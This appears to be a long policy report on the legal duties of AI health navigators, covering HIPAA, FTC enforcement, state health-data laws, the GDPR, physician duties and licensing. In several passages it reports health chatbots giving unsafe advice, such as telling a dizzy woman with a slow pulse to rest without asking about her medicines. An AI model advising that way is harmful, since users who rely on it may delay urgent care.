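HIPAA binds "covered entities" and their "business associates." Covered entities are health plans, the clearinghouses that process medical claims, and health-care providers that conduct certain transactions electronically, which includes almost every clinic and hospital. Business associates are companies that handle identifiable health information for covered entities, such as the supplier of a hospital's record system. Whether HIPAA protects health information depends on who holds it, so a blood-pressure reading is protected in a clinic's file but usually not in a fitness app.

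According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the HIPAA rules no longer protect health information once an app receives it from a clinic at the patient's direction, if the app is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. The clinic isn't liable for what the app does next, even if the app suffers a breach. The clinic also generally may not refuse the request because it distrusts the app. For example, HHS says the clinic must send the record even if the app does not encrypt the data it stores.

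For years, patients struggled to get copies of their own records, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 pushed providers and software companies to release them to apps of the patient's choice. Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* points out that patients' right to their records also lets b.well pull those records into ChatGPT, which takes them outside HIPAA.

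The result changes if the clinic supplies the app. HHS says a provider could be liable for an app that handles records on its behalf. Amazon's assistant for One Medical patients appears to fit this description, since One Medical is a medical practice offering the tool to its own patients. OpenAI, by contrast, does not intend Health in ChatGPT for clinical use and signs no business associate agreements for it. HIPAA could therefore protect a question about a lab result in one chatbot but not the same question in the other.

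HIPAA protects less than many patients assume. A clinic may use records for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking the patient each time. EPIC notes that HIPAA no longer applies to the data once the clinic removes identifying details by an approved method. Liu and Liu warn that removing these details works less well when a company can combine records with long streams of data from devices and conversations, because patterns in the data may identify a person.

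HIPAA also gives patients no right to sue, so those who object to a leak have to rely on other laws, sometimes with success. In July 2026 a federal judge in California gave final approval to a $47.5 million settlement with a health plan accused of putting other companies' trackers on its website and apps (Mealey's, *Final Approval Granted To $47.5M Settlement Over Exposed Patient Data*, 2026).

### The Federal Trade Commission

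The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal enforcer for health data that HIPAA does not cover. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, so the FTC can act against a developer that promises to keep health data private and then shares it. The remedy is weak because the FTC usually cannot impose a fine for a first violation of section 5 alone.

The Health Breach Notification Rule covers companies outside HIPAA that offer a "personal health record", which the FTC defines as an electronic record that can draw information from multiple sources and is managed mainly for the individual. A navigator that reads both a watch and a clinic's file fits that description closely. If someone acquires identifiable health information without the person's authorization, the company must notify that person within 60 days. It must also notify the FTC and, for larger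 breaches, the news media. Each violation can cost the company more than $50,000.

The FTC amended its Health Breach Notification Rule in 2024 to make clear that it covers health apps and that a breach includes a company's disclosure of data without permission, as well as hacking. The rule still does not cover everything a user might object to. For example, a developer that trains its own model on health conversations has not clearly disclosed them to anyone.

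The FTC first enforced the rule against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs. In February 2023 the agency alleged that GoodRx had sent information about users' medications and health conditions to Facebook, Google and other companies after promising not to. GoodRx admitted no wrongdoing but paid a $1.5 million penalty and accepted an order that permanently bars it from sharing health data for advertising. The same year, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million in customer refunds to settle similar allegations under section 5.

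These cases concern promises and disclosure. The FTC could treat a false claim that records are "always up to date" as deceptive, but its health-privacy enforcement has focused on advertising, not outdated medication lists.

### The Flo Health cases

The litigation over Flo, an app that tracks menstrual cycles and pregnancy, shows that a regulator and a private lawsuit can treat the same conduct very differently. The app contained software kits from Facebook, Google and the analytics company Flurry, which recorded in-app events that could reveal that a user was menstruating or trying to become pregnant. According to MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*, the FTC said the data were linked to an advertising identifier and not explicitly to names or addresses. Flo settled with the FTC in 2021. It paid no fine, but it had to tell users about the past sharing and get their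 permission before sharing health information again.

Users also sued. The class in *Frasco v. Flo Health* covers people in the United States who entered menstruation or pregnancy information between November 2016 and February 2019, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc* (2026), a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the law firms representing them. Google agreed to pay $48 million, Flo $8 million and Flurry $3.5 million, for a total of $59.5 million. On October 29, 2026, Judge James Donato said he would give the settlements final approval, though he cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5%, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

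The $56 million settlement is modest for the number of people involved. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo App's $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod* (2026) put the class at roughly 12 million, or about $5 a person before legal fees. People who filed a claim will receive more than that if most of the class did not.

Meta refused to settle. In August 2025 a jury found that it had violated section 632 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law written with telephones in mind. Section 632 forbids recording a confidential communication without everyone's consent. The law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, which is why the amount at stake is so much larger. A lawyer for the users estimated up to 1.6 million claimants (Bloomberg Law, *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users*, 2025). At $5,000 each, Meta could owe $8 billion, the upper figure reported in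 *Google, Flo privacy settlement 'seems fine'* (Swift, 2025). Judge Donato refused to overturn the verdict in September 2025, and Meta is appealing (Open Class Actions, *$59.5M Flo Period Tracker Privacy Settlement*).

The verdict matters for health navigators because it was against a company that received the data, not the app the users had chosen. A firm that supplies an analytics kit, or perhaps an AI model, cannot assume that only the app's developer will be liable. But the law behind the verdict concerns secret recording, so a developer that obtains clear consent, or that uses conversations only for its own purposes, would have a much stronger defence.

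In October 2026, Google announced a multi-year partnership between its health coach and Flo, and told TechRadar that the coach's sign-up process includes explicit consent (*'Google Health Coach onboarding incorporates explicit consent'*).

### State health-data laws

Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, is the strongest American statute written for this gap. It protects information that a company can reasonably link to a person and that identifies that person's past, present or future health. It expressly includes health information that a company infers from other data, even by machine learning, so it covers both a user's pulse readings and the conclusion, drawn from them, that the user has a heart condition.

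A company needs consent to collect or use such data beyond what the requested service requires. It needs separate consent to share them, and to sell them it needs a signed authorization that expires after a year. Consent must be a clear affirmative act, and accepting general terms of use is not enough. People can obtain their data, see who has received them and have them deleted. They can also sue under the state's consumer-protection law, whereas HIPAA gives them no right to sue.

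However, the Act gives no right to correct an error, so even this law would help the woman with the outdated list erase it but not correct it. General privacy laws in California and most of the other states that have them include a right to correct personal data, usually on request and with exceptions. None of these laws requires the developer to look for errors unprompted, as a careful pharmacist would.

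Nevada has a similar health-data law, but it does not include the right to sue. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) acknowledges that information in Health in ChatGPT may fall under both the Washington and Nevada laws.

California comes closest to treating software companies like physicians. Its Confidentiality of Medical Information Act treats a business as a health-care provider if it offers consumers software designed to maintain medical information so that they can manage it, or for the diagnosis, treatment or management of a condition. A navigator that stores imported records probably qualifies, and the business would then owe confidentiality under the Act much as a clinic does. But the legislature specified that this does not make the business a health-care provider under any other law, so the Act does not impose a doctor's other duties.

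Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in November 2025. It would extend protections like HIPAA's to health apps and wearable devices. A narrower House bill, the My Body, My Data Act, would limit the collection of reproductive-health data to what a service needs. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 if they haven't become law. Until Congress acts, a user's rights depend heavily on the state where she lives.

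### The European approach

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the use of personal data, whatever type of institution holds them. It gives most duties to the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data. A "processor" handles data on a controller's instructions and has fewer duties.

In the woman's case, the clinic would be the controller of its own file, and the developer would be the controller of the navigator's copy. The connector would probably be the developer's processor if it only fetched records on instruction. The foundation-model company might also be a processor while it only ran the model, but it would become a controller if it kept the conversations to improve its own products. The woman would not be a controller, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activity. Her record would still be protected after she moved it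 from the clinic to the app, because the developer has full GDPR duties of its own.

Health data belong to a special category that companies may not use unless an exception applies. For a consumer app, the usual exception is explicit consent for a specified purpose, so consent to receive advice about dizziness does not automatically cover training a model or targeting advertisements. The category includes data that reveal a person's health indirectly. In a 2024 case about a German pharmacy, the EU's Court of Justice held that orders for medicines count as health data even when no prescription is needed.

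The GDPR also contains the accuracy duty that American law lacks. The controller must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for their purpose. People can get a copy of their data and have it corrected or completed, normally within a month. The controller must then tell those it has shared the data with about the changes, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

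How accurate the medication list must be depends on its purpose. A three-month-old list might be accurate enough for a yearly statistical summary but dangerously out of date for advice about a slow pulse. A developer that never refreshed the list, or never asked about recent changes before giving such advice, would struggle to show that it had taken every reasonable step. The woman could claim compensation for damage caused by the breach, but she would have to prove that the drug missing from the list led to the bad advice and the fall.

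The duty has limits with inferred data, and the GDPR governs the data that go into the advice better than the reasoning. European courts treat opinions and assessments of a person as personal data, so she can ask for the software's judgment that her pulse was harmless. Correcting it is harder, since a developer may answer that the record accurately shows what the software concluded.

The GDPR's penalties are heavier than the FTC's, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But enforcement varies by country and can take years, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to make it easier to use personal data in developing AI. The comparison is also partly theoretical for the best-known product, because OpenAI did not offer its early health space in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom,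 according to *What is ChatGPT Health?*, an OpenAI help page from the first half of 2026.

### Access under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, builds on the GDPR's general rights by making access to health records more practical. Patients will be able to see their electronic records immediately and free of charge, download them in a common European format, and find out which professionals have viewed them. They will also be able to request corrections online and add information themselves, which the record must mark as coming from the patient. The woman could use this last right to enter the missing drug without waiting for the clinic or presenting her entry as a doctor's.

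Most of these rights will apply from March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and from March 2031 for laboratory results, medical images and hospital discharge reports. The regulation also lets researchers and public bodies apply to use health data for approved purposes, but forbids using data obtained that way for advertising or for decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance. It sets separate labelling rules for wellness apps.

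A European patient will be able to download a record and give it to a navigator, just as an American can send one through b.well. HIPAA usually stops covering the American record after that transfer, while the GDPR still covers the European one.

### What developers promise, and what happens when the promise changes

OpenAI's terms for health data changed twice in 2026. At first, the company kept health conversations in a separate space and promised on its help page not to use those chats, files or memories to train its foundation models, although one answer on that page added "by default". In July it ended the separation and made the promise firmer. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records*, reported that the company would not use medical information for training or ad targeting, whatever the user's other settings. In early November, OpenAI's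 help page still applied this promise to conversations that used connected data.

The notice of November 19 is narrower. OpenAI still promises not to use the synced data themselves to train its foundation models or target advertisements. But it may now use conversations that refer to the data, and content derived from them, to improve its models, depending on the user's ChatGPT settings. For consumer accounts, the setting allows training unless the user turns it off, according to *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on the critical blog The AI Downside that cites OpenAI's documentation. The post adds that opting out does not affect data already used.

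OpenAI will not train on the laboratory file that a user connects, but it may train on the conversation in which ChatGPT explains the results to her. That conversation can contain the same numbers, along with her symptoms and worries. OpenAI has narrowed its advertising promise in the same way. The new notice rules out targeting based on synced data but no longer mentions conversations that use that data. This doesn't show that OpenAI targets advertisements based on such conversations, only that the notice no longer rules it out.

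| Subject | OpenAI's terms in late November 2026 | What US law could enforce if they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None on synced data; conversations about the data depend on the user's setting | The FTC could challenge new uses of data collected under an old promise; Washington requires consent for purposes the company had not disclosed |
| Advertising | No targeting based on synced data | The FTC could act on a broken promise or an unauthorized disclosure; Washington requires separate consent for sharing |
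| Retention | Synced data deleted within 30 days of disconnection; conversations kept until the user deletes them | Washington and many other states give a right to deletion; there is no general federal right |
| Sale | No sale of personal data, but possible disclosure in a business transaction | Washington requires signed authorization for a sale, but exempts many mergers and bankruptcies |

In *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (EPIC, 2026), EPIC senior counsel Sara Geoghegan said that the company behind ChatGPT Health was bound only by its own promises and could change its terms at any time. The connector b.well disagrees in *The Higher Floor*, arguing that data can leave HIPAA without losing strong protection. b.well has a commercial interest in this view, but it is partly right. Washington's law gives users rights to delete their data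 and to sue that HIPAA does not, and the FTC can punish a company for breaking a promise. Geoghegan's point holds better for users in states without such a law, and for changes a company announces before making them.

The FTC puts some limit on those changes. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, the maker of Hooked on Phonics. The company had promised not to share customers' data, then rewrote its policy and rented out data it had collected under that promise. It settled. In 2024 FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow training could be unfair or deceptive. OpenAI's November notice does not specify whether the new terms cover conversations held under the old ones. If they do, the Gateway case gives the FTC a basis to object. If they cover only later conversations, the FTC Act offers users little beyond the chance to read the notice and change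 the setting.

Washington's law could be more demanding. If training is not necessary for the service a user asked for, the company needs the user's clear affirmative consent, and a setting that is on by default would be a weak form of consent. OpenAI might argue that improving the assistant is part of providing it, or might obtain consent on another screen, but neither approach is certain to succeed.

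Some promises have a stronger outside enforcer. When Google bought Fitbit, it committed to the European Commission not to use Europeans' Fitbit health data for Google advertising for at least ten years, and the Commission made that commitment a binding condition when it approved the deal in December 2020. Google made the same promise to users elsewhere, but there it is only company policy. Apple's app-store rules forbid apps to use Apple Health data for advertising, and Apple can remove an app that breaks them. Apple therefore has power over what happens to the woman's pulse reading, but she has no right to make Apple enforce those rules.

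A court order may override a company's privacy promises. In May 2025 a federal judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The ongoing obligation ended that September. Bankruptcy raises a similar problem, which critics of the health product mentioned in January to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data were among its most valuable assets. A nonprofit led by its co-founder bought the business for $305 million and promised to keep the existing privacy policies. Customers could not choose the buyer, though they could delete their accounts before the sale.

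## Which of a physician's duties could a software company owe?

A software company could carry out most of a physician's duties in some form, but American law does not generally require it to. Referral and follow-up suit software well because it can send messages at any hour. Loyalty is harder for a company that also earns money from advertising or from its own clinics. Competent care is the hardest duty to transfer, because software cannot examine anyone and nobody has settled whether to judge it against a doctor, a careful developer or another AI system.

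### How a doctor comes to owe a duty

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, publishes a code of ethics. Under the AMA's *Opinion 1.1.1 Patient-Physician Relationships* (2026), the relationship begins when a physician starts to serve a patient's medical needs, usually at the patient's request but sometimes without one in an emergency. From then on, the physician must be competent, use sound judgment on the patient's behalf and put the patient's welfare ahead of personal gain. The AMA's ethics council bases these duties on the inequality between patient and physician, because a sick person has little choice but to trust someone with knowledge and resources the patient lacks.

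The code is not law, and most American courts require a doctor-patient relationship before a person can sue for malpractice. Minnesota is an exception. In the Minnesota Supreme Court case *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), a nurse practitioner phoned a hospital because she believed her patient, Susan Warren, had an infection and needed to be admitted. Richard Dinter, the hospital doctor who took the call, attributed Warren's abnormal test results to diabetes. The nurse said he also told her Warren did not need to be admitted, which he disputed. Warren went home, and three days later her son found her dead of sepsis.

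Although Dinter had never treated Warren, the court held that a doctor acting professionally owes a duty to a person who will foreseeably rely on the advice and suffer harm if it is careless. It did not decide whether Dinter had been careless. The court had reasoned the same way in 1919, about a doctor who wrongly told the parents of a girl with scarlet fever that she was no longer contagious, and in 1980, about a lawyer who told a woman that she had no case.

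This reasoning partly fits health navigators, because a developer can easily foresee that a dizzy user will rest if the software tells her to. But the Minnesota rule applies to professionals, and Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* found that US courts had almost universally declined to hold software engineers to the professional standards of doctors and lawyers. Free speech is another obstacle. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* includes law professor Claudia Haupt's view that the US Constitution broadly protects people who give wrong medical advice outside a professional relationship.

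### Competent advice without an examination

Doctors already advise people remotely, and the AMA requires more of them as they become more involved in a person's care. A doctor who supplies content for a website or health app must ensure it is objective and accurate. A doctor who answers an individual's question online should also explain the limits of the service, tell the person how to arrange further care, and encourage them to inform their regular doctor. A doctor who provides clinical care remotely must meet the same standards as in an in-person visit.

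A navigator that reads a woman's records and interprets her symptoms does more than publish general content, so the rules for individual advice are a reasonable minimum for its developer. The rules for clinical care become relevant as the software gets closer to diagnosis.

Under the same AMA rules, a doctor who cannot examine a patient must get the necessary information another way, for example from a professional at the patient's side or from a remote measurement. The lack of an examination does not excuse bad advice. The dizzy woman's watch had already supplied her pulse, and one question about her medicines would probably have supplied the rest. If she could not answer, the software could have told her that it could not judge the danger and sent her to someone who could.

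Memory helps less than one might expect, because software that stores everything will also store an outdated medication list, and nothing in the list shows that a drug is missing. A developer could have the software check any medicine list with the user before interpreting a symptom that a medicine might cause. It could also have the software stop and refer the user whenever an essential fact is unavailable. The Oxford experiment suggests that these rules, though easy to write, are hard to follow in real conversations.

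### Consent, confidentiality and loyalty

The duty of informed consent developed largely in cases about surgery. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not told a patient that a back operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. A federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would consider important. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), a doctor had not explained the danger of refusing a test for cervical cancer, and California's Supreme Court extended the duty to cover the risks of refusing a test.

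The California case is the closer comparison, because a navigator often advises people to wait. To obtain something like informed consent, the software would have to tell the woman what a slow pulse with dizziness could mean, what might happen if she rested, and which changes would mean she should go to hospital at once. General terms of use that she accepted months earlier would not give her this information.

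A patient would also need to know who is advising her. The Hastings Center's *A Patient's Journey with Medical AI* describes an imaginary patient who sends a photograph of a dark spot on her neck to her clinic's chatbot and believes a person is replying. The bioethics centre asks whether proper consent would require comparing AI and physician error rates. Developers could not yet give an honest overall error rate, but they could disclose the particular emergencies their products have missed.

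Confidentiality is easier to apply to a software company. The AMA treats information gathered in a patient's care as confidential and warns that disclosing it for commercial purposes without consent undermines trust. A developer can adopt that rule whatever privacy law requires, but would find the exceptions more difficult. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious threat to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. A company that accepted the whole duty would have to decide, across millions of conversations, when to break a user's confidence.

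A physician's duty of loyalty includes disclosing conflicts of interest as well as keeping confidences. John Moore's doctor removed his spleen to treat leukaemia and then used its cells to develop a profitable cell line. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the court held that a doctor must disclose research and financial interests that could affect medical judgment. A developer that trains its models on health conversations has a research interest of this kind. Amazon has a financial interest because its assistant can send One Medical patients to clinics that Amazon owns.

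A duty of loyalty would require a developer at least to disclose its own interests. A stricter developer would also test whether those interests influence the software's advice, for instance by entering identical symptoms with and without a company clinic nearby and comparing the answers.

Loyalty matters more when software nudges its users. *A User-Focused Transdisciplinary Research Agenda for AI-Enabled Health Tech Governance* (Arney, Senges and colleagues, 2019) warns that a coach that helps people reach their health goals can be hard to tell apart from an app that uses those goals as a pretext for manipulation. It argues that users must be able to count on the system to serve their interests as they define them. A person who wants to sleep better has not agreed to let the app persuade her to buy a mattress.

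### Referral and follow-up

A physician's responsibility can continue after the conversation ends. Under the AMA's Pat
ient rights guidance (2022), a physician should help coordinate necessary care with other professionals. Before stopping treatment that a patient still needs, the physician should also give enough notice and reasonable help in finding an alternative.

Software could do some of this better than most doctors. An hour after telling the woman to rest, the navigator could ask whether she was still dizzy, read her pulse again and tell her to go to hospital if it remained low. It could give her a one-page summary of her readings and symptoms for the emergency department. ChatGPT's unprompted updates already include the main parts of such a system.

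The limits of the duty are harder to set. Nobody expects a family doctor to watch a patient's pulse through the night, but a company that receives a reading every few minutes could do it. Constant monitoring would produce false alarms, and a user who believed the software was monitoring them might ignore a symptom while waiting for an alert. A more workable duty would cover advice the software has already given. If the software told someone with a possibly serious symptom to wait, it would have to check back. At all other times, it would have to make clear that it was not monitoring the user.

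The rule against abandoning a patient also has an equivalent for software companies, which withdraw products, replace models and end subscriptions. A developer could give users notice, a usable copy of their data and a list of unfinished matters, such as a blood test they were due to repeat. Without this, a user who relied on the software to track her care may lose the record of what she was supposed to do next.

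### Three possible standards of care

Courts decide whether advice was careless by comparing it with a standard of care, and the standard for doctors is changing. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) explains that courts traditionally judged physicians by what physicians customarily do, which let the profession set its own legal standard. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that summarises US law, approved a new definition of reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent (quoted in *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability*, Healthcare Perspectives Blog, 2025). Under this definition, a jury can sometimes find a common practice inadequate. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and King, 2025) cautions that many courts will keep relying on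 prevailing practice for now.

There are three candidates for a health navigator:

- **A reasonable physician.** The court compares the software's advice with what a competent doctor would have told the same person by telephone. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale supports a version of this. He argues that the maker of a device offering diagnoses should meet the standard of the physician it replaces.
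- **A reasonable developer.** The court looks at how the company designed, tested, monitored and corrected the product. One bad answer does not settle the matter.
- **A reasonable AI system.** The court compares the answer with what other competent systems would have produced from the same information.

These standards give different results in the case of the woman with the slow pulse, depending on facts the original story left open. The table adds three invented sets of facts.

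| Added facts | Reasonable physician | Reasonable developer | Reasonable AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tested slow-pulse conversations thoroughly, and this was a rare failure | Careless, because a competent doctor would have asked about her medicines | Probably not careless | Careless if comparable systems would have asked |
| The developer never tested such conversations, but most rival systems also advise rest | Careless | Careless | Probably not careless |
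| A week earlier she asked only about tiredness, and most rival systems would have noticed that her pulse was falling | Probably not careless, because a doctor on the telephone would seldom have had the readings | Depends on whether the developer had reason to add such a check | Careless |

In the second row, the developer cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors were equally lax. A federal appeals court established this principle in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Tug owners generally did not supply radios, but the court held that a whole industry can fall behind what ordinary care requires.

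The physician standard protects the woman best in the first two rows, and she could use it without access to the company's test results. But it requires choosing a hypothetical doctor to compare the software with. Letting that doctor read six months of pulse data would hold the software to something hardly any real doctor does, while leaving the data out would ignore the information that makes a navigator worth using. Doctors also disagree with each other, as they did over the asthma cases in the ChatGPT Health test.

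Under the AI standard, ChatGPT Health's errors on ketoacidosis with laboratory results would count against it, because six other models made none. But those models may have been better than anything available when ChatGPT Health answered. A standard that rises with every release also gives developers little warning of what they must achieve. The AI standard may also excuse a mistake that several navigators share because they run on the same foundation model.

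Haupt's *Artificial Professional Advice* asked in 2019 what happens to the standard of care when AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis. The question is now practical because OpenAI reported in 2026 that its model outperformed physicians on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical tasks that includes consultations and documentation (Becker's Physician Leadership, *Physicians' evolving relationship with AI in 5 notes*). Where software reliably does better, a physician standard would excuse errors that a developer could have prevented. But the benchmark does not measure how well members of the public do with the software's help, so it cannot justify dropping the physician standard for a consumer product.

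### The argument from trust

The case for physician duties starts with the user, who receives personal advice, is likely to rely on it, and cannot judge whether it is right. Haupt argues that regulators should therefore begin with the law that already governs professional advice, including licensing, malpractice and duties of loyalty, and change it only where it does not work for AI. She was writing mostly about software that doctors use, and considered software that advises patients directly the greatest challenge to this approach.

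The inequality in knowledge may be greater between a navigator's developer and its user than between a doctor and a patient. The developer can see how the software performed in thousands of test conversations, while the user sees one fluent answer.

Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argues more broadly that online companies become "information fiduciaries" when people have to trust them with personal data. A fiduciary must act loyally and carefully for someone who has placed trust in them, as doctors must for their patients and lawyers for their clients. Balkin gives these companies narrower duties than a doctor's. Their main duty is not to invite people's trust and then use their data against them.

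This would forbid the developer to exploit what it knows about the woman's heart, but it would not clearly require the software to ask about her medicines. Haupt goes further in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, where she maintains that a service of a professional nature should carry a professional's own duties, with no need for Balkin's analogy.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and the law professor David Pozen criticised Balkin's theory in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that company directors already owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders, and that a second duty to users would conflict with the first. They also thought that a business such as Facebook, which depends on targeted advertising, has interests opposed to its users' in a way that a doctor's practice does not. They feared that a vague duty of loyalty would make such companies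 look trustworthy and draw attention away from stronger measures, such as restricting their business models or market power. Balkin replied in 2020 that directors must obey the law while pursuing profit, so legislation could put users' interests first.

Khan and Pozen's criticism applies less to health navigators than to social networks. People consult a navigator for expert help, much as they consult a doctor, and subscriptions give some developers income that does not depend on advertising. But OpenAI's narrowed advertising promise still allows the sort of conflict they described.

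Employers, insurers and financial pressure can also interfere with a physician's commitment to the patient, as the AMA's ethics council acknowledges. But a doctor employed by a profit-making hospital can refuse an instruction that would harm a patient, and may lose their licence for obeying it. No individual at a software company is in that position towards the woman.

### One design for millions of users

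The lack of an individual to discipline is also an argument against physician duties. Haupt accepts that professional discipline suits AI poorly, because the threat of punishment may change a doctor's behaviour but will not change a model's. She considers disciplining the programmers, but finds that this makes less sense the more the system's behaviour comes from machine learning.

The objection is weaker when the duty falls on the company. A company responds to penalties, and one correction to its software can reach every user, whereas a licensing board has to correct bad doctors one at a time. Another answer is to have physicians direct health AI, as the AMA wants (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). There would then be a person to discipline, but navigators would lose some of the speed and low cost that attract people to them. This would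 also suit the AMA's members, whose work the software may replace.

A more serious difficulty is that a developer sets one policy for all users, while a doctor judges one patient at a time. If the developer made the software more cautious about slow pulses, it would send the dizzy woman to hospital, but also some healthy runners whose pulse is naturally low and who felt lightheaded after standing up quickly. A court hearing her case would see her injury but not the runners' unnecessary visits. If courts judged each answer separately by a physician standard, developers would have a strong reason to send too many people to hospital. Doctors have a similar incentive, but one developer's choice affects millions of people.

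Developers might also respond to the threat of liability by closing their products or by answering every question with advice to see a doctor, which would most hurt people who have no doctor. The lower courts in the Warren case had a similar worry about doctors, according to the AMA's *More physicians being sued by patients they've never treated*. They feared that doctors would stop taking informal calls from colleagues if those calls could lead to liability. Keith Porcaro's *Gray Advice* (2024) describes people who go online for help that they cannot get from health professionals, and then find products of poor quality.

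How much people would lose without a product depends on how useful it is. The public would have lost little without the 2024 chatbots in the Oxford experiment, since people chose care about as well without them. The navigators of late 2026 may be more useful, but researchers have not run the same comparison with them. The access argument is therefore a better reason to limit the duties carefully than to impose none.

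### Disclaimers and the user's choice

Developers often respond to the comparison with physicians by telling users that the software is not a physician. Haupt discusses an early example, an Amazon Alexa health tool called Dr. A.I., whose disclaimer said that it "is not a doctor". She doubted that the disclaimer settled the question. A person who asks a question aloud and hears one reply may take it as the correct answer, whereas a website may list several possible causes of a symptom.

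Warnings have also become rare in the answers. eMarketer, a market-research company, reported on a study that found medical disclaimers in 26% of AI outputs in 2022 and 1% in 2025. The researchers did not count a suggestion to see a doctor as a disclaimer on its own. The terms of service may still contain a warning, but few people reread them when they have symptoms.

Courts rarely let doctors and hospitals avoid their duties by contract. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had made a patient give up his right to sue for negligence before admitting him. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreement because the patient needed care and had no real power to bargain. The malpractice volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* contains a section headed "No Waiver of Liability".

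It also has a section on agreements to nonstandard care, which leaves patients some freedom to choose. In *Schneider v. Revici* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that a patient could knowingly take on the risks of an unconventional cancer treatment. But the choice has to be informed, and the woman did not know that her medication list was incomplete or that the software would not ask about it.

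An opinion piece published by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, argues that patients should have the same autonomy with AI that they already have with a Google search. The point is reasonable, because an adult can decide to consult an imperfect source, and the woman was freer to close the app than Tunkl was to leave the hospital. But the app read her records, interpreted her pulse and told her to rest, which a search engine does not usually do. The developer therefore encouraged the reliance that it warned her against in its disclaimer. This dispute is already in court. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking emergency treatment, and OpenAI maintains in response that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*.

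A warning matters ethically to the extent that it helps a person protect herself. The woman learned nothing about her slow pulse from "Not for diagnosis," but she could have acted on a warning such as "I cannot tell whether this is dangerous until I know which medicines you take." Explaining a service's limits is only one of several duties in the AMA's rules for online advice, so a doctor who gives even a useful warning must still tell the patient how to get further care.

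The user can reasonably waive some duties that exist for her convenience. She may turn off follow-up messages, or disconnect the software from her clinic and accept less informed advice. The company would find it much harder to justify asking her to accept a conflict of interest it has not disclosed, or a dangerous fault that it found in testing and she cannot discover.

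## Do medical licensing laws reach software?

Medical licensing laws are broad enough to cover some health navigators, but it is unsettled whether they apply to a company whose software answers questions. A developer that presents its product honestly as software faces little risk from the newer laws on medical titles, but more from the older laws against unlicensed practice, because these forbid diagnosis and treatment without a license, whatever title the adviser uses. Several states have restricted AI therapy, while Utah has relaxed its rules so that an AI system can renew prescriptions.

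### Practising medicine and claiming a title

Licensing statutes usually forbid unlicensed people to practise medicine and, separately, to use a doctor's title. A plumber who sets broken arms is practising medicine, even if he tells every patient that he is a plumber. If he only printed "M.D." on his business cards and treated nobody, he would violate just the ban on using the title.

California has a law of each type. Section 2052 of its *Business and Professions Code* applies to "any person" who, without a certificate, practises or advertises practising any system of treating the sick, or who diagnoses, treats, operates on or prescribes for a physical or mental condition. The penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment, or both. Anyone who aids the offence faces the same punishment. In theory, that could include a foundation-model company that knew what the developer was doing.

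Since January 1, 2026, Section 4999.9 of the same code has extended California's bans on misusing health-care titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those titles in its advertising or answers. It also forbids wording that implies that advice given through AI comes from a licensed human. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the relevant licensing board can ask a court to stop it.

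A navigator that identifies itself as software does not violate section 4999.9 by telling a dizzy user to rest, no matter how bad that advice is. A product sold as an "AI doctor" is a harder case. The name might not imply that a human is replying, but California already restricts the title "doctor", and the developer is now responsible for using it.

### "Person", "diagnose" and "treat"

A developer's weakest defence is that it is not a "person" under section 2052 of California's Medical Practice Act. The Act defines "person" to include corporations, although only a human being can hold a medical licence. The company also need not examine anyone itself to violate the section. The Immigrant Legal Resource Center's *B&P C 2052* cites *People v. Perry* (2010), in which a California appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who owned a medical marijuana practice but treated no patients. The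 decision is unpublished, so other California courts cannot rely on it as precedent. The practice also involved human staff.

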